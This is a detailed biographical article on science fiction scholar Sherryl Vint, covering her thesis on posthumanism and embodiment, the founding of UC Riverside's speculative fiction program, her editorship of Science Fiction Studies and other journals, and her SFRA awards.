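# Sherryl Vint: career and work of a science fiction scholar

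## Education, first university posts and first book

Sherryl Vint (born 1969) is a science fiction scholar who trained in Canada and joined the University of California, Riverside in 2012. She is Distinguished Professor of Media and Cultural Studies and of English there, according to New Books Network's *About Sherryl Vint*. She is also managing editor of the journal *Science Fiction Studies*.

Science fiction studies, the field that shares the journal's name, is the academic study of science fiction in print, film, television and other media. Vint also uses the broader label speculative fiction, which covers stories about worlds unlike ours, whether or not their science is accurate. She told Joey Eschrich, in *Sherryl Vint on Science Fiction and Biopolitics* (2014), that arguments over which stories have valid enough science to count as science fiction rarely help anyone.

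The terms "posthumanism" and "the subject" also recur in her early work. Posthumanist thinkers question the idea that a human being is a self-contained mind, separate from its body, other animals and machines. Critical theorists use "the subject" to mean a person understood as the product of language, culture and power, in contrast to the everyday idea that a person exists first and takes on a culture afterwards.

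Vint came to science fiction in graduate school, whereas many of her colleagues, she told Eschrich, were already fans when they entered English departments. In her acceptance statement for the SFRA Award for Lifetime Contributions to SF Scholarship, printed in *SFRA Review*, she credits Douglas Barbour, her PhD supervisor at the University of Alberta, with introducing her to the genre. She found science fiction writers exploring the questions that most excited her in critical theory, and changed her planned area of study. She gave a slightly different reason in the UCR Center for Ideas and Society's *In Focus* (2021), saying that the genre's connection to utopian thought had decided her. The two reasons are compatible, since the theory she was reading dealt with how society might be different.

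Veronica Hollinger, the external examiner of the thesis and later a fellow editor, had written essays on gender that gave Vint a model of the scholar she wanted to become. Her other model was "A Cyborg Manifesto", an essay by the feminist theorist of science Donna Haraway. Haraway's cyborg is part organism and part machine, and belongs to social reality as much as to fiction. Vint took from Haraway a way of working at boundaries and considering bodies, technology, fiction and ethics together. She told Eschrich that she was never obsessed with cyborgs as such. The title of her thesis, *Problematic Selves and Unexpected Others* (2000), comes from a sentence of Haraway's about science fiction. Neither the thesis nor the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vint, Sherryl* lists her earlier degrees.

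### The argument of the thesis

Vint begins with how a person's identity forms. Following Freud and the philosopher Judith Butler, she holds that the ego is built from identifications with other people and with images. Rejection shapes a person just as much. Someone becomes a man partly by disowning whatever he counts as feminine, and he then has to guard that boundary. Vint attributes the vehemence of sexism, racism and homophobia to the fear that the disowned other might resemble oneself.

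Vint draws on the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser to explain why the same few identities keep recurring, since people should vary more than they do if every identification were open to everyone. For Althusser, ideology is the set of assumptions that makes one arrangement of society look like common sense. He compared the way it works to hailing someone, and called this interpellation. A person who answers the call has recognized herself as the one addressed. The identities exist before anyone answers, and people answer unconsciously, so they take the resulting identity for their own inner nature.

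Whatever falls outside the available range is, in Butler's phrase, not "culturally intelligible". Vint's example is an infant born with the genitals of both sexes. Doctors who assume there are exactly two sexes pick one and operate. A society that thought of sex as a continuum might not operate. Vint does not claim that the second society would be more natural, and she points out that it could develop its own finely graded ranking.

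This raises the question of who is left to resist. Vint answers by separating the subject from the self. The subject is the whole changing set of a person's identifications, many of them unconscious and in conflict, while the self is the stable person that the subject believes itself to be. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan treated the self as an illusion, but Vint keeps it because people can act on it. A woman can accept the call to be a woman and still choose how to occupy that position, for instance as a feminist, and so change what it means. Vint concedes that unconscious desires may undermine the choice. A harder problem is that the self making the choice is itself a product of the ideology it is supposed to resist. Her distinction allows for political action but doesn't show how much is possible.

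She treats the body in the same way. Where custom gives men the first share of the food, women grow up smaller, and people then take their size as proof that they are naturally weak and need less to eat. She borrows the image of the Möbius strip, a band with a half twist and therefore only one side, from the philosopher Elizabeth Grosz. Inner life and the outward body that culture marks run into each other like the strip's two apparent sides, and neither can be reduced to the other. She therefore disagrees with theorists such as Arthur and Marilouise Kroker, who had written that the body no longer exists in technological society. Vint replies that only people with wealth and influence are in a position to think so, not those who live by physical work or who lack the medicine that could erase the effects of an illness.

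In Vint's argument, fiction gives readers something to identify with. She sides with the critic Jim Collins, who saw popular culture as many competing messages among which audiences have to choose, against older Marxist critics who had dismissed it as a drug for the masses. Science fiction is especially useful to her because its readers can take so little for granted. In an example she takes from the novelist and critic Samuel R. Delany, "she turned on her right side" may describe a woman rolling over or switching on the power to half of her body. Readers have to put their ordinary assumptions aside for a while to work out which world they are in. Vint also draws on the novelist Suzy McKee Charnas, who argued that a realist who wants a free woman as heroine has to make her an exception in an unfree society, while a science fiction writer can invent a society in which such women are the norm.

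Vint concludes that a critical reading of these novels shows what a culture takes for granted, and that new representations may help to change it. The first claim is much safer than the second. As evidence that people now learn from popular culture what they once learned elsewhere, she cites internet discussions, film reviews and her own conversations, and she admits in a note that the conversations are not a statistically valid sample. The introduction includes no measurement of how reading science fiction affects readers. She also warns that new technologies of the body can bring new kinds of exclusion along with new freedoms.

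### A worked example: Gwyneth Jones's Aleutians

The first chapter discusses the British novelist Gwyneth Jones's trilogy *White Queen*, *North Wind* and *Phoenix Café*. Aliens called Aleutians land on Earth in 2038 and stay for about three hundred years. The humans expect superior beings with telepathy and faster-than-light ships, while the Aleutians expect people much like themselves and hope to trade. The Aleutians communicate through the Common Tongue, a mixture of gesture, cultural training and chemical signals that the humans mistake for telepathy.

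Aleutians believe they will each be reborn in a later generation. Every cell nucleus holds the potential for three to five million individuals, and a chemical event determines which of them a body will express. The young Aleutian then studies recordings of past lives until he recognizes one of the people in them as himself. He models his life on those records and leaves new ones for his successor.

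Vint reads this as Althusser's hail with a biological mechanism added. The recordings serve as the call, and an Aleutian answers it by recognising himself in them. He experiences this as discovering his true self, although priests make the recordings and first filter each life through the state religion.

Jones's novels also include "halfcastes", humans who alter their bodies to match the Aleutians' hermaphrodite form and refuse to identify as male or female. They search old films for their own past selves. They use only twentieth-century films, because earlier periods left no moving images and the Aleutians reject later technology. As a result, the halfcastes reject gender but still model themselves on the sex roles in those films. Vint argues that the novels' first readers were surrounded by the same films and also modelled themselves on the people in them.

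She also looks for the process outside fiction, in the psychologist Jane Ussher's interviews with lesbians. Most of the women felt that their lesbian identity had always been part of them, but they commonly described it as a vague sense of difference that became definite only when they came across lesbians in popular culture, medical writing or the talk around them. The parallel with the Aleutians is close, but such memories cannot show how much of the identity came from these representations and how much was already there.

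### From the thesis to *Bodies of Tomorrow*

After her doctorate, Vint stayed at Alberta on a postdoctoral fellowship, with a project on science studies and science fiction. The author note to her essay "Both/And: Science Fiction and the Question of Changing Gender", written for the online magazine *Strange Horizons*, mentions the fellowship. SF Encyclopedia dates the essay to 18 February 2002 and counts it as her first nonfiction of interest to the genre.

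In it she compares two novels whose characters can easily change sex. Bron, in Delany's *Trouble on Triton*, becomes a woman in order to be the deferential companion he believes heroic men deserve. He is no happier for it, and other characters repeatedly challenge his idea of what women are. Hildy, in John Varley's *Steel Beach*, becomes interested in clothes on becoming a woman, which the narrator attributes to a personal quirk. Vint thinks Delany exposes the stereotype, while Varley reintroduces it disguised as free choice. She concludes that an invented world where anyone can change sex unsettles gender only if readers think hard about what the changes imply. This is a useful correction to the thesis, which can more easily leave the impression that unfamiliar bodies are enough to unsettle gender.

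University of Toronto Press published the revised thesis as *Bodies of Tomorrow: Technology, Subjectivity, Science Fiction*. SF Encyclopedia gives 2007, while the publisher's page has 2006. Vint called it her "dissertation-turned-book" when she spoke to Eschrich, and the tables of contents of the thesis and the book support that description.

| Thesis (2000) | Book (2007) |
|---|---|
| Introduction: Problematic Selves and Unexpected Others | Introduction: Problematic Selves and Unexpected Others |
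| 1. The World of the Body and the Body of the World (Jones) | 1. Gwyneth Jones: The World of the Body and the Body of the World |
| 2. Posthuman Bodies in the Genetic Age (Octavia Butler and Iain Banks) | 2. Octavia Butler: Be(com)ing Human |
| | 3. Iain M. Banks: The Culture-al Body |
| 3. Return of the Repressed Body (William Gibson, Pat Cadigan and Raphael Carter) | 4. Cyberpunk: Return of the Repressed Body |
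| | 5. Raphael Carter: The Fall into Meat |
| 4. Material Girls in a Material World (Neal Stephenson and Jack Womack) | 6. The World and the Text and the World in the Text (Womack and Stephenson) |
| Conclusion: Towards a Critical Posthumanism | Conclusion: Towards an Ethical Posthumanism |

In the thesis, Vint had paired Octavia Butler with Iain Banks as two ways of leaving the "natural" body behind. Butler's humans interbreed with an alien species, and the citizens of Banks's Culture, a rich interstellar civilization, exchange body parts at will. In the book, each author has a separate chapter. The book also no longer places Carter's *The Fortunate Fall*, about a reporter whose implanted chip suppresses her desires, under the heading of cyberpunk, the 1980s movement whose heroes live through computer networks. The conclusion shrank from about a sixth of the thesis to about a tenth of the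 book. The conclusion's new adjective is a smaller change than it looks, because Vint had already written in the thesis abstract that a critical posthumanism must include "a ground for ethics".

In *Bodies of Tomorrow*, Vint defends an embodied posthumanism. She argues against the Extropians, who hope to remake humanity through technology, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who promoted uploading minds into computers. In her view, they carry on Descartes's division of mind from body while presenting it as the future. Alejandro Lozano, who reviewed the book in 2021 for the *Journal of Science Fiction*, says its two main claims are that struggles over representation are also political struggles over who counts as a valid subject, and that a new, posthuman subject is now being defined. He credits Vint with showing that the hackers in Gibson's and Cadigan's novels, whom many readers remember for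 despising the flesh, are well aware of their bodies. His short review is nearly all summary, and he raises no objections.

David N. Samuelson (2010) reviewed *Bodies of Tomorrow* for the journal *Utopian Studies*. He called the book "an excellent example of its kind", praised its lucid style and its notes, and thought it faithful to the novels. He noted, however, that Vint's reading of Gibson's *Neuromancer* leaves out the two artificial intelligences whose struggle drives the plot.

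Samuelson's larger complaint was that the discussion leaves out most people, who he thought were unlikely to be either helped or enslaved by posthuman technology. He added that a global catastrophe could make the whole subject moot. Vint had partly answered him in her thesis, which said that only the privileged can treat the body as out of date, but that argument does not address catastrophe. Samuelson also doubted that she would reach the people who mattered. He expected readers already committed to the rights of women and gay people to find her prescriptions sensible, but thought that the engineers and entrepreneurs building the technology might never open the book and that few science fiction readers would come across even the novels she had chosen. This criticism is more damaging, because Vint's case for studying popular fiction depends on that fiction reaching a public. He also suspected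 that people would come to accept altered bodies as human, as they had accepted transplant patients, and that people had suffered far more for their skin colour than for any prosthesis.

### St. Francis Xavier and Brock

When the book came out, Vint was an assistant professor of English at St. Francis Xavier University in Nova Scotia. This comes from an undated author note on the publisher's page, so her start date can only be placed between early 2002, when she was still a fellow at Alberta, and about 2007.

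Her next post was at Brock University in Ontario, though the year she moved there from Nova Scotia is uncertain. An undated biography on LibraryThing describes her as an associate professor at Brock and co-editor of the journal *Extrapolation*. SF Encyclopedia lists her on the journal's editorial board in 2009 and 2010. The biography mentions only one book of her own, *Bodies of Tomorrow*, which suggests it was written before her second, *Animal Alterity*, appeared in 2010. She was still at Brock in the spring of 2012, when Science 2.0 published the programme for a science fiction symposium at Riverside on 17 May. The programme lists her as professor of English and some other speakers as assistant or associate professors, so Brock may have promoted her to full professor by then. She left for Riverside later that year.

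## The science fiction program at UC Riverside

The program began with the university library's Eaton Collection of Science Fiction and Fantasy, which marked its fiftieth year in January 2019, according to UC Riverside. The collection has more than 300,000 items, according to UCR Magazine (2025). It includes books, fanzines (amateur magazines made by and for fans) and photographs from decades of fan conventions, and the librarians have also invested in manga and games. The university also ran a conference named after the collection. From 2008, its meetings regularly drew several hundred people.

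Riverside had no academic program in science fiction. Stephen Cullenberg, then dean of the College of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences, decided to create one, and the university hired new faculty for it, according to UC Riverside's *Welcome to Speculative Fictions and Cultures of Science!*. Rob Latham, a professor of English, arrived first. According to the university's announcement of a spring lecture series, excerpted in Gizmodo's *UC Riverside Solidifies Its Reputation As Haven for Science Fiction Studies*, the creative writing department was looking for a science fiction writer, and another department planned to hire a second scholar the following year. Latham hoped that three specialists would be enough to establish "an academic unit in Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies". The novelist Nalo Hopkinson became professor of creative writing, and Vint came from Brock in 2012.

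*The Eaton Collection and UC Riverside Libraries* (2013), a report from the Association of Research Libraries, credits the collection with helping to attract "two leading literary scholars and an award-winning creative writer", evidently Latham, Vint and Hopkinson. A former chancellor had called the collection, the academic program and the conference a "three-legged stool". In about 2012 the dean set aside $30,000 from a grant to buy films and other media for a new member of the program. The report does not name the person, but Vint, who arrived that year and works on film and television, is the most likely candidate.

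### Who founded it

Some biographies give Vint sole credit for the program; Political Theology Network's *Sherryl Vint*, for example, says she "founded" it. In *In Conversation with… Sherryl Vint* (2024), Vint told Christabel Scaife, an editor at Liverpool University Press, that she was hired "with the task of creating an academic program". According to UC Riverside, however, the dean decided that there should be a program, and the new hires and existing members of the college then founded it together.

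The university's version fits the dates better. Latham had proposed the unit, under the name it later took, before Vint was at Riverside, and he was already teaching in a PhD track on science fiction, science and literature in the comparative literature department. Science 2.0 reported at the time that the organizers of the May 2012 symposium, where Vint spoke as a visitor from Brock, hoped to create a degree program. The idea therefore didn't originate with Vint, but she did much of the work of building the program. She was collecting nominations for its book prize before it formally opened, directed it jointly with Latham in its early years, and then led it for much of the following decade. "Co-founder" is therefore more accurate than "founder".

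The PhD specialization opened in fall 2013 as Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies. The undergraduate minor was still awaiting approval when the program released its announcement, which TheoFantastique preserved in *Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies at UC Riverside*. The organizers expected the minor to give the doctoral students something to teach.

### How it works

At the University of California, a designated emphasis is a recognized specialization that a PhD student adds to a degree in a home department. A Riverside student can earn a doctorate in English or history, for example, while completing the science fiction requirements. In 2013, ARL described the emphasis as a first step towards a degree in the field. In early 2025, the program still consisted of the emphasis and the minor.

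Most of the courses belong to other departments. In UC Riverside's *Director's Report*, the current director, andré carrington, listed some of those on offer for 2023–24. Along with a graduate seminar in science fiction, students could take Eric Schwitzgebel's course on the philosophy of mind, a media studies course called "Imagining Extreme Environments", a class in making virtual reality games, and a dance seminar on dark matter and Black performance. Doctoral students can count an undergraduate course if they also enroll in it for graduate credit, with the consent of the instructor and the director. Each doctoral student also does an independent study on a topic of their own. A steering committee from six departments, including anthropology and philosophy, works with the director.

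Michael Pfirrmann-Pugh, one of the students in UC Riverside's *Beyond the Bindings of Speculative Fiction*, is writing an English dissertation on Black queer fiction since the 1990s. He has also studied how artists use Black hair to convey a character's persona, and was the first graduate student to teach the university's course on Black superheroes. He valued being "able to dabble", which he said most PhD programs do not allow.

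The emphasis is open to doctoral students in any subject, but its recent graduates come from a narrower range. Of the six carrington congratulated in 2023 on completing the requirements, four were in English and two in comparative literature. An earlier graduate, Jalondra Davis, earned her doctorate in ethnic studies and has since returned to Riverside as an assistant professor of English. These few cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the program has more often introduced literary scholars to other disciplines than drawn scientists or social scientists to literature.

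### Why fiction and science studies

The other half of the program is science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make science and technology within particular societies and how the results change those societies. An STS scholar might spend a year in a laboratory watching how its members decide what counts as a result, or trace how a medical category came into use. Many universities have STS programs, but Riverside's organizers claimed in 2013 that theirs was unusual in giving a central place to popular culture, especially science fiction. They argued that science fiction lets people try out technologies in their imagination, expresses their hopes and fears about technical change, and shapes public understanding of science.

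In 2014, Vint gave Eschrich her own reasons, saying that science fiction writers had worked through many of the legal and ethical problems of new technologies long before anyone could build them. She granted that the writers often got the technical details wrong. Her claim was that they had asked what an invention would do to families, personal identity or the idea of a person, not that they had predicted it. This is easier to defend than a claim about prediction, because a story can raise a good question about cloning even if its biology is badly wrong. It leaves open whether the people who later made the laws or the technologies learned from the stories.

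Vint's example of *ReGenesis*, a Canadian television series, shows why she wanted students to know about institutions as well as plots. The series follows an agency that handles epidemics across Canada, the United States and Mexico. The Ontario Genomics Institute helped pay for it, and episodes ended with a few minutes of educational material on the science. Vint thought this material taught viewers something and calmed unfounded fears, but also prepared them to accept security measures that the government already wanted. A critic who looked only at the story would miss that last effect, and a historian of genomics policy might miss it by never watching the program.

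Vint hoped students would learn to think critically about how science affects daily life, and learn something about how earlier writers and scientists had argued over the same issues. Her colleagues in the program included anthropologists and people who did ethnographies of scientific communities, studying them closely by observing them at work.

Vint made a related case to other academics through a working group on the cultures of science. In *The Cultures of Science*, a summary for the University of California Humanities Research Institute, she wrote that science and technology studies and science fiction studies had overlapping concerns but had seldom worked together. Companies had begun to treat science fiction as a source of product ideas, and she wanted to balance that interest with the genre's tradition of social criticism. *ReGenesis* illustrates why commercial use and social criticism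 are hard to separate, since a story can question a technology and make it familiar at the same time.

### Alternative Futurisms

The program's largest early project was about race. In April 2014 it held a conference on Latino science fiction, which the university believed to be the first in the country. Participants told the organizers that they wanted more chances to meet and discuss their work. Vint, Latham and Hopkinson then won $175,000 from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation for a Sawyer Seminar, a year of events and courses on a single theme. The seminar, "Alternative Futurisms", began in September 2015.

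Miller said in a university press release that the plan was to bring together African American, Latino, Native American and Asian American writers, artists and scholars. They would examine how colonialism had shaped science fiction and how writers of color were using the genre for social change. Vint said in the release that "the canon is not monolithically white", meaning that writers of color had long contributed to science fiction and that scholars were now reconsidering which works belong to it.

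The year's events included a panel on speculative fiction of the African diaspora in November 2015 and an event on Caribbean science fiction and fantasy in March 2016. The seminar closed on 9 June 2016 with a one-day conference, "Narrating the Future". Vint told the Center for Ideas and Society, Riverside's humanities center, that the organizers had achieved their goal of "reorienting how one might approach the study of speculative fiction". She was speaking as an organizer in the week of the conference, too early to know whether scholars elsewhere had changed their approach. The seminar's effect on the program is easier to see, as Black speculative fiction is now prominent in its teaching. carrington's first book was *Speculative Blackness* (2016), on race in science fiction.

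### The book prize

The program also gave an annual prize for a scholarly book on the intersection of popular culture and science. The first call for nominations, in the British Society for Literature and Science's *Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Book Prize*, was for books published in 2012 and excluded edited collections and books with more than two authors. The judges, Latham, Vint and Patrick Sharp of California State University, Los Angeles, planned to announce the winner in April 2013, some months before the program's first students could enroll.

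Vint chaired the jury the next year, when it chose David Wittenberg's *Time Travel: The Popular Philosophy of Narrative*. Wittenberg relates time travel stories to changing ideas of time in physics. According to the summary published by the International Association for the Fantastic in the Arts (IAFA), he treats these stories as a laboratory for basic questions about narrative, history and the self. When a traveler meets his earlier self, for instance, the question of what it means to be one person over time becomes a practical problem. The book suited the program because its argument depends on both physics and fiction.

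Vint won the prize in 2022 for *Biopolitical Futures in Twenty-First-Century Speculative Fiction*. SFRA Review's *2022 SFRA Award Winners* (2022) mentions a committee but does not name its members. Vint had served on the jury a year earlier, but nothing in the notice suggests that she took part in judging her own book. Still, a prize from a program she helped found is weaker evidence of the book's standing than an outside award would be. Science Fiction Awards Database's *SFRA Awards Winners By Category* lists no later winner, but it also omits every winner before 2020, so the prize may have continued.

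### A new name and new directors

By January 2017 the program had become Speculative Fictions and Cultures of Science. Miranda Butler, who organized a panel on Charles Darwin to celebrate the change, wrote in *New Approaches to Darwin* (2017) that the new name better described the range of research across departments. Her panel reflected that range, with one speaker discussing Darwinian feminism in early science fiction and another discussing Darwin's scientific book on how insects fertilize orchids. The new name also matched Vint's preference for the term "speculative fiction".

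The minor kept the program's old name, as did the book prize for several years. Paweł Frelik, who chaired the prize jury, used the new name in *Remarks on the Speculative Fictions and Cultures of Science Book Award 2020* (2021), but the 2022 notice of Vint's award used the old one.

Vint and Latham were co-directors when the university announced the Mellon grant. The Online News Association listed Vint simply as director for its 2015 conference. She was still director in the summer of 2017, when Riverside hosted the annual meeting of the Science Fiction Research Association (SFRA), the field's oldest professional society. In UCR Library's *UC Riverside Hosts Science Fiction Research Association Conference* (2017), she credited Milagros Peña, by then dean of the college, without whose support "we wouldn't even have started down the path".

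carrington joined the Riverside faculty in 2020 and became director in 2023, according to the university's magazine. That September he wrote that he was pleased to "return" as director, which may mean that he had already served a term, and he thanked Vint for her leadership. He had first come to Riverside to read the Eaton Collection's fanzines for his doctoral dissertation.

Under carrington, the program helped revive the Eaton Conference. Miller's press release had announced a conference for fall 2015, to coincide with the opening of the Sawyer Seminar, but it apparently never took place, since UC Riverside's *Reviving a Science Fiction Tradition* gives 2013 as the last year of the original series. The library held an online symposium in January 2025, and carrington and four graduate students organized a two-day conference on campus that April on the theme "Reimagining the Archive". The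 draft schedule listed nine panels (UC Riverside, 2025). The keynote speakers, Malik Gaines and Alexandro Segade, presented "Star Choir", a music and video project inspired by Octavia Butler. carrington said that the new version would prioritize emerging scholars and artists, whereas the conferences of 2008 to 2013 had honored famous figures such as Ray Bradbury and Ursula K. Le Guin.

### Vint's titles at Riverside

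Vint's early post was in the English department. Eschrich introduced her in 2014 as a professor there and in the science fiction program, and the university still called her a professor of English in June 2016.

Her appointment in Media and Cultural Studies came later, or at least appears later in her biographies. UC Merced's undated biography, *Sherryl Vint*, lists both departments. It uses the program's new name but mentions none of her books from 2020 onwards, which places it between about 2016 and 2020. The Center for Ideas and Society also listed her under both departments during the pandemic, when she had been at Riverside for eight years.

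She was chair of English by September 2023, when carrington thanked her for her "continued support" as chair. She may have directed the program at the same time, since the University of Zaragoza's *Sherryl Vint*, a biography from 2022 or later, lists both positions.

The title "Professor of Science Fiction Media Studies" is harder to date. Scaife used it in August 2024, and SF Encyclopedia still used it in October 2025, placing the post in the English department. The title would fit the job Vint took in 2012, particularly if the dean's $30,000 was for her. By 2026 she was a Distinguished Professor in both departments, according to New Books Network.

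## Journals, professional service and awards

Vint had been editing academic journals for several years when she moved to Riverside. *Extrapolation*, the oldest of the three she has worked on, dates from 1959 and was the first academic journal to cover science fiction and fantasy, as she told Eschrich. The online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists her on the journal's editorial board in 2009 and 2010. Editorial board members often only give advice, but Vint described herself to Eschrich as a former editor of the journal, so she probably helped to run it.

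### *Science Fiction Film and Television*

Vint founded *Science Fiction Film and Television* with Mark Bould of the University of the West of England, with whom she has also written and edited books. The first issue came out in spring 2008, according to UNACH's *Science fiction film and television*, a record in a Chilean library catalogue. Liverpool University Press published the journal twice a year.

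Vint told Eschrich that many of the most visible works and conversations in science fiction were in film and television, but the field's journals mostly published on literature. Many good film journals existed, but they often treated science fiction as less serious than other genres. Scholars therefore had few obvious places to send an essay on a science fiction series. The new journal also published on digital games.

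Vint stopped editing *Science Fiction Film and Television* sometime between about 2015 and early 2023. Routledge still described her as an editor in its biography for *Science Fiction and Cultural Theory*, a reader that SF Encyclopedia dates to 2015. By February 2023, when the journal issued its *Science Fiction Film & Television journal call for submissions/reviews*, the editors were Gerry Canavan, Dan Hassler-Forest and Ida Yoshinaga. SF Encyclopedia's entry on Vint, updated in October 2025, can be read as saying that she still edits the journal, but Liverpool University Press' *Science Fiction Film and Television* (2025) lists her only as a founder.

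The press was advertising for two new editors and particularly wanted people who worked on Black film and speculative fiction or on exchange across the Pacific, including animation and video games. A year earlier, Vint had told Scaife that she expected research on digital games to grow, though the subject was outside her expertise.

She also co-edited the press's book series Liverpool Science Fiction Texts and Studies, which includes her own *Animal Alterity*. She told Scaife that new ideas in a field often first reach a wider readership in journals. She also wanted presses to try other forms, such as books written as exchanges between scholars, and short books, like novellas, that would provoke further research.

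### *Science Fiction Studies*

R. D. Mullen of Indiana State University and Darko Suvin of McGill University founded *Science Fiction Studies* in 1973. It comes out three times a year and publishes articles on science fiction and reviews of scholarly books, but no fiction. According to its entry in the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, the journal has probably published more good, substantial articles than any of its competitors. The entry praises its work on European science fiction, utopias, feminism and the nature of the genre, but criticizes its jargon and its patchy coverage of genre science fiction, the stories written for the genre's regular readers.

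UC Press (2025), which publishes *Science Fiction Studies*, calls it the premier journal in its field. The journal's record in the SFRA's annual essay prize is better evidence than its publisher's description: 17 of the 30 winners that SFRA lists from 1990 to 2020 first appeared there.

Authors send their articles, of 5,000 to 15,000 words, to Vint. The editors then put each one through three stages, which *Science Fiction Studies* sets out in its editorial policies:

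1. The editors read the article and decide whether it might be publishable.
2. If they think so, they send it to outside consultants for blind review, in which the reviewers do not know who wrote it.
3. If the outside reviews are positive, one of the editors works with the author to prepare the article for publication.

The editors can therefore reject an article before any outsider has read it, and they continue to edit the ones they accept. Articles must not have appeared in English before, but they may have been published in other languages.

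Vint joined *Science Fiction Studies* as one of several editors. She told Eschrich in 2014 that she had been lucky, because the editors had invited her. She had been at *Extrapolation* first, so the invitation must have come between about 2009 and 2014. In 2020 she counted six colleagues on the board, including Arthur B. Evans of DePauw University, the managing editor, who had been an editor since 1991. Evans stepped down in 2024 and Vint succeeded him. The journal then listed seven other editors.

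The SF Encyclopedia lists Vint as editor only from the March 2025 issue. That date fits her work as managing editor, since Evans had left the year before, but she had already been one of the editors for at least ten years. The encyclopedia's entry on the journal also describes it as "edited by Sherryl Vint" from that issue, which could suggest that she edits it alone.

The publisher changed at the same time, from SF-TH Inc. to University of California Press, which took over with the March 2025 issue and now handles subscriptions. The journal had been based at DePauw since 1992, and its older material remains on the DePauw website.

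The first issue from the new publisher was about Southeast Asian speculative fiction as "slipstream", a label for writing that falls between realism and the fantastic genres. Weihsin Gui, the guest editor, told UC Press that research on Asian speculative fiction had mostly covered East and South Asia. He also defended the term "speculative fiction" against critics who find it too broad because it includes fantasy, magical realism and horror. He thinks this breadth helps critics treat non-realist writing by non-Western and minority authors as literature rather than as evidence about their cultures. Work on the issue probably began before Vint took over, so it is weak evidence of her editorial policy.

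On 15 July 2026 Vint hosted a discussion among the journal's editors for New Books Network, a podcast publisher. Her guests were Stephen Dougherty, Colin Milburn, Patrick Sharp, Lisa Swanstrom and the book review editor, Phoenix Alexander. Alexander is the science fiction librarian at Riverside, where the journal's managing editor also works.

The articles listed in New Books Network's *Inside Science Fiction Studies* range from a dialogue by Suvin in the journal's first year to a book review from March 2026. They include Veronica Hollinger's introduction to a 1990 issue on women in science fiction, a 1991 special issue on postmodernism, and John Rieder's "On Defining SF, or Not" (2010). The encyclopedia also counts feminism, postmodernism and the definition of the genre among the journal's strengths.

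### Science and Popular Culture

Vint also edits the book series Palgrave Studies in Science and Popular Culture. Its first volumes appeared in 2017, according to Springer Professional's *Palgrave Studies in Science and Popular Culture* (2017). The series covers how people imagine science and the meanings they attach to it. In a call that IAFA circulated, Vint invited proposals on any genre of popular culture and gave the Space Race of the 1950s and synthetic biology as examples of periods when science and the cultural imagination had come together.

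The publisher describes the series as "conceived in dialogue" with science and technology studies, the field that also makes up half of the Riverside program. The series is meant to give the humanities a larger place in that field. Palgrave's *About this book series* lists Bould, Milburn and Oron Catts of the University of Western Australia on the nine-member advisory board. One volume, edited by Marcus K. Harmes and Richard Scully, is about universities in popular culture, so the series' definition of "science" is loose.

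### The International Association for the Fantastic in the Arts

Vint was president of the IAFA from 2016 to 2019. The association grew out of a conference that Robert A. Collins of Florida Atlantic University first held in 1980, when many academics were hostile to fantasy and science fiction. He had sent out 5,000 fliers, hoping for perhaps a dozen papers, and received more than 600. SFRA members had recently rebuffed Roger Schlobin, a fellow organizer, for suggesting that they add "fantasy" to the description of what their society studied. Collins's conference covered every kind of fantastic literature, and attendees of the third meeting formed the association in 1982.

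Vint first attended IAFA's conference in 2000, the year of her thesis, and later headed its division for science fiction literature and theory. She stood for first vice president a decade later. In her candidate's statement, published by IAFA, she wrote that leading scholars' comments on her papers had made her a better scholar, and she promised support for graduate students. She beat Judith Collins McCormick by 19 votes to 18, as Murphy reported in *election results*.

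The first vice president puts together the annual conference program, schedules the papers and oversees an award for graduate students. The president runs the association, including its journal and awards, and recruits the conference's special guests, according to IAFA's *Elections*. After her term, Vint chaired the committee that ran the association's next elections, in the winter of 2019–20.

### Awards

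Vint's known awards are all from the SFRA, except for the 2022 book prize from the Riverside program. "Speciesism and Species Being in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*", her essay on the Philip K. Dick novel, appeared in *Mosaic* in March 2007 and won her first SFRA award in 2008, the Pioneer Award for the best critical essay of the year. The SFRA renamed the prize the Innovative Research Award in 2019, and Vint's recent biographies use the new name.

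SF Encyclopedia also credits her with the Thomas D. Clareson Award, given for service to the field, such as teaching, editing, mentoring and organizing meetings. SFRA's *Thomas D. Clareson Award* lists Vint as the 2019 winner, between Hollinger and the Chinese scholar Wu Yan, and Locus' *2019 SFRA Awards* (2019) reports that the association honored that year's winners at its June conference in Honolulu. Two years later, Vint gave the speech for another winner, Grace Dillon, whom she credited with establishing the study of Indigenous Futurisms as an area of scholarship (Vint (2021), in *Remarks on the Thomas D. Clareson Award for Distinguished Service 2020*).

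Vint received the SFRA Award for Lifetime Contributions to SF Scholarship in 2020. According to the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry *Pilgrim Award*, the association has given the award since 1970, normally for a body of work rather than a single book, and a new committee chooses the winner each year. Until 2019 it was called the Pilgrim Award, after *Pilgrims through Space and Time*, a book by its first winner, J. O. Bailey.

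Vint's lifetime award from the SFRA is best dated to 2020, when she received it, although the association's own pages give two different years. SFRA's *2020 Awards* (2020) announced it under that year, when the pandemic had prevented members from meeting in person. Her acceptance statement in SFRA Review, however, appears under the heading "2019", probably because SFRA's *Awards* assigns each award to the calendar year before the conference at which the association presents it. The next year's award, which Hollinger received in 2021, likewise has "2020" in its heading. The SFRA does not apply this rule consistently, since its list for the Clareson Award puts the prize that Vint received in June 2019 under 2019.

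Joan Gordon chaired the committee, which needed about five minutes to decide, and wrote its statement. She had found Vint's scholarship invaluable since *Bodies of Tomorrow*, and *Animal Alterity* had been very important to her own work on animals in science fiction. She also praised Vint for building up science fiction at Riverside, training graduate students, leading the IAFA and founding a journal with Bould. "Most importantly of all in my universe", she wrote, Vint was a co-editor of *Science Fiction Studies*.

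Gordon and Evans, two of the committee's three members, were also editors of *Science Fiction Studies*. The third, Amy Ransom, was not on the journal's board. Gordon acknowledged the connection and said that the other editors shared her opinion of Vint. She and Evans had seen firsthand how much work Vint did for the journal, but they were hardly impartial judges of a colleague.

Evans was also on the next year's committee, which chose Hollinger, another editor of the journal. SFRA Review's *Remarks on the Lifetime Contributions to SF Scholarship Award 2020* (2021) describes the decision as "quick, easy, and inevitable". Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, because the scholars best qualified to judge a career have often worked with the candidate. Vint won her 2008 award before she joined *Science Fiction Studies*, for an essay published elsewhere, so it is less open to this objection.

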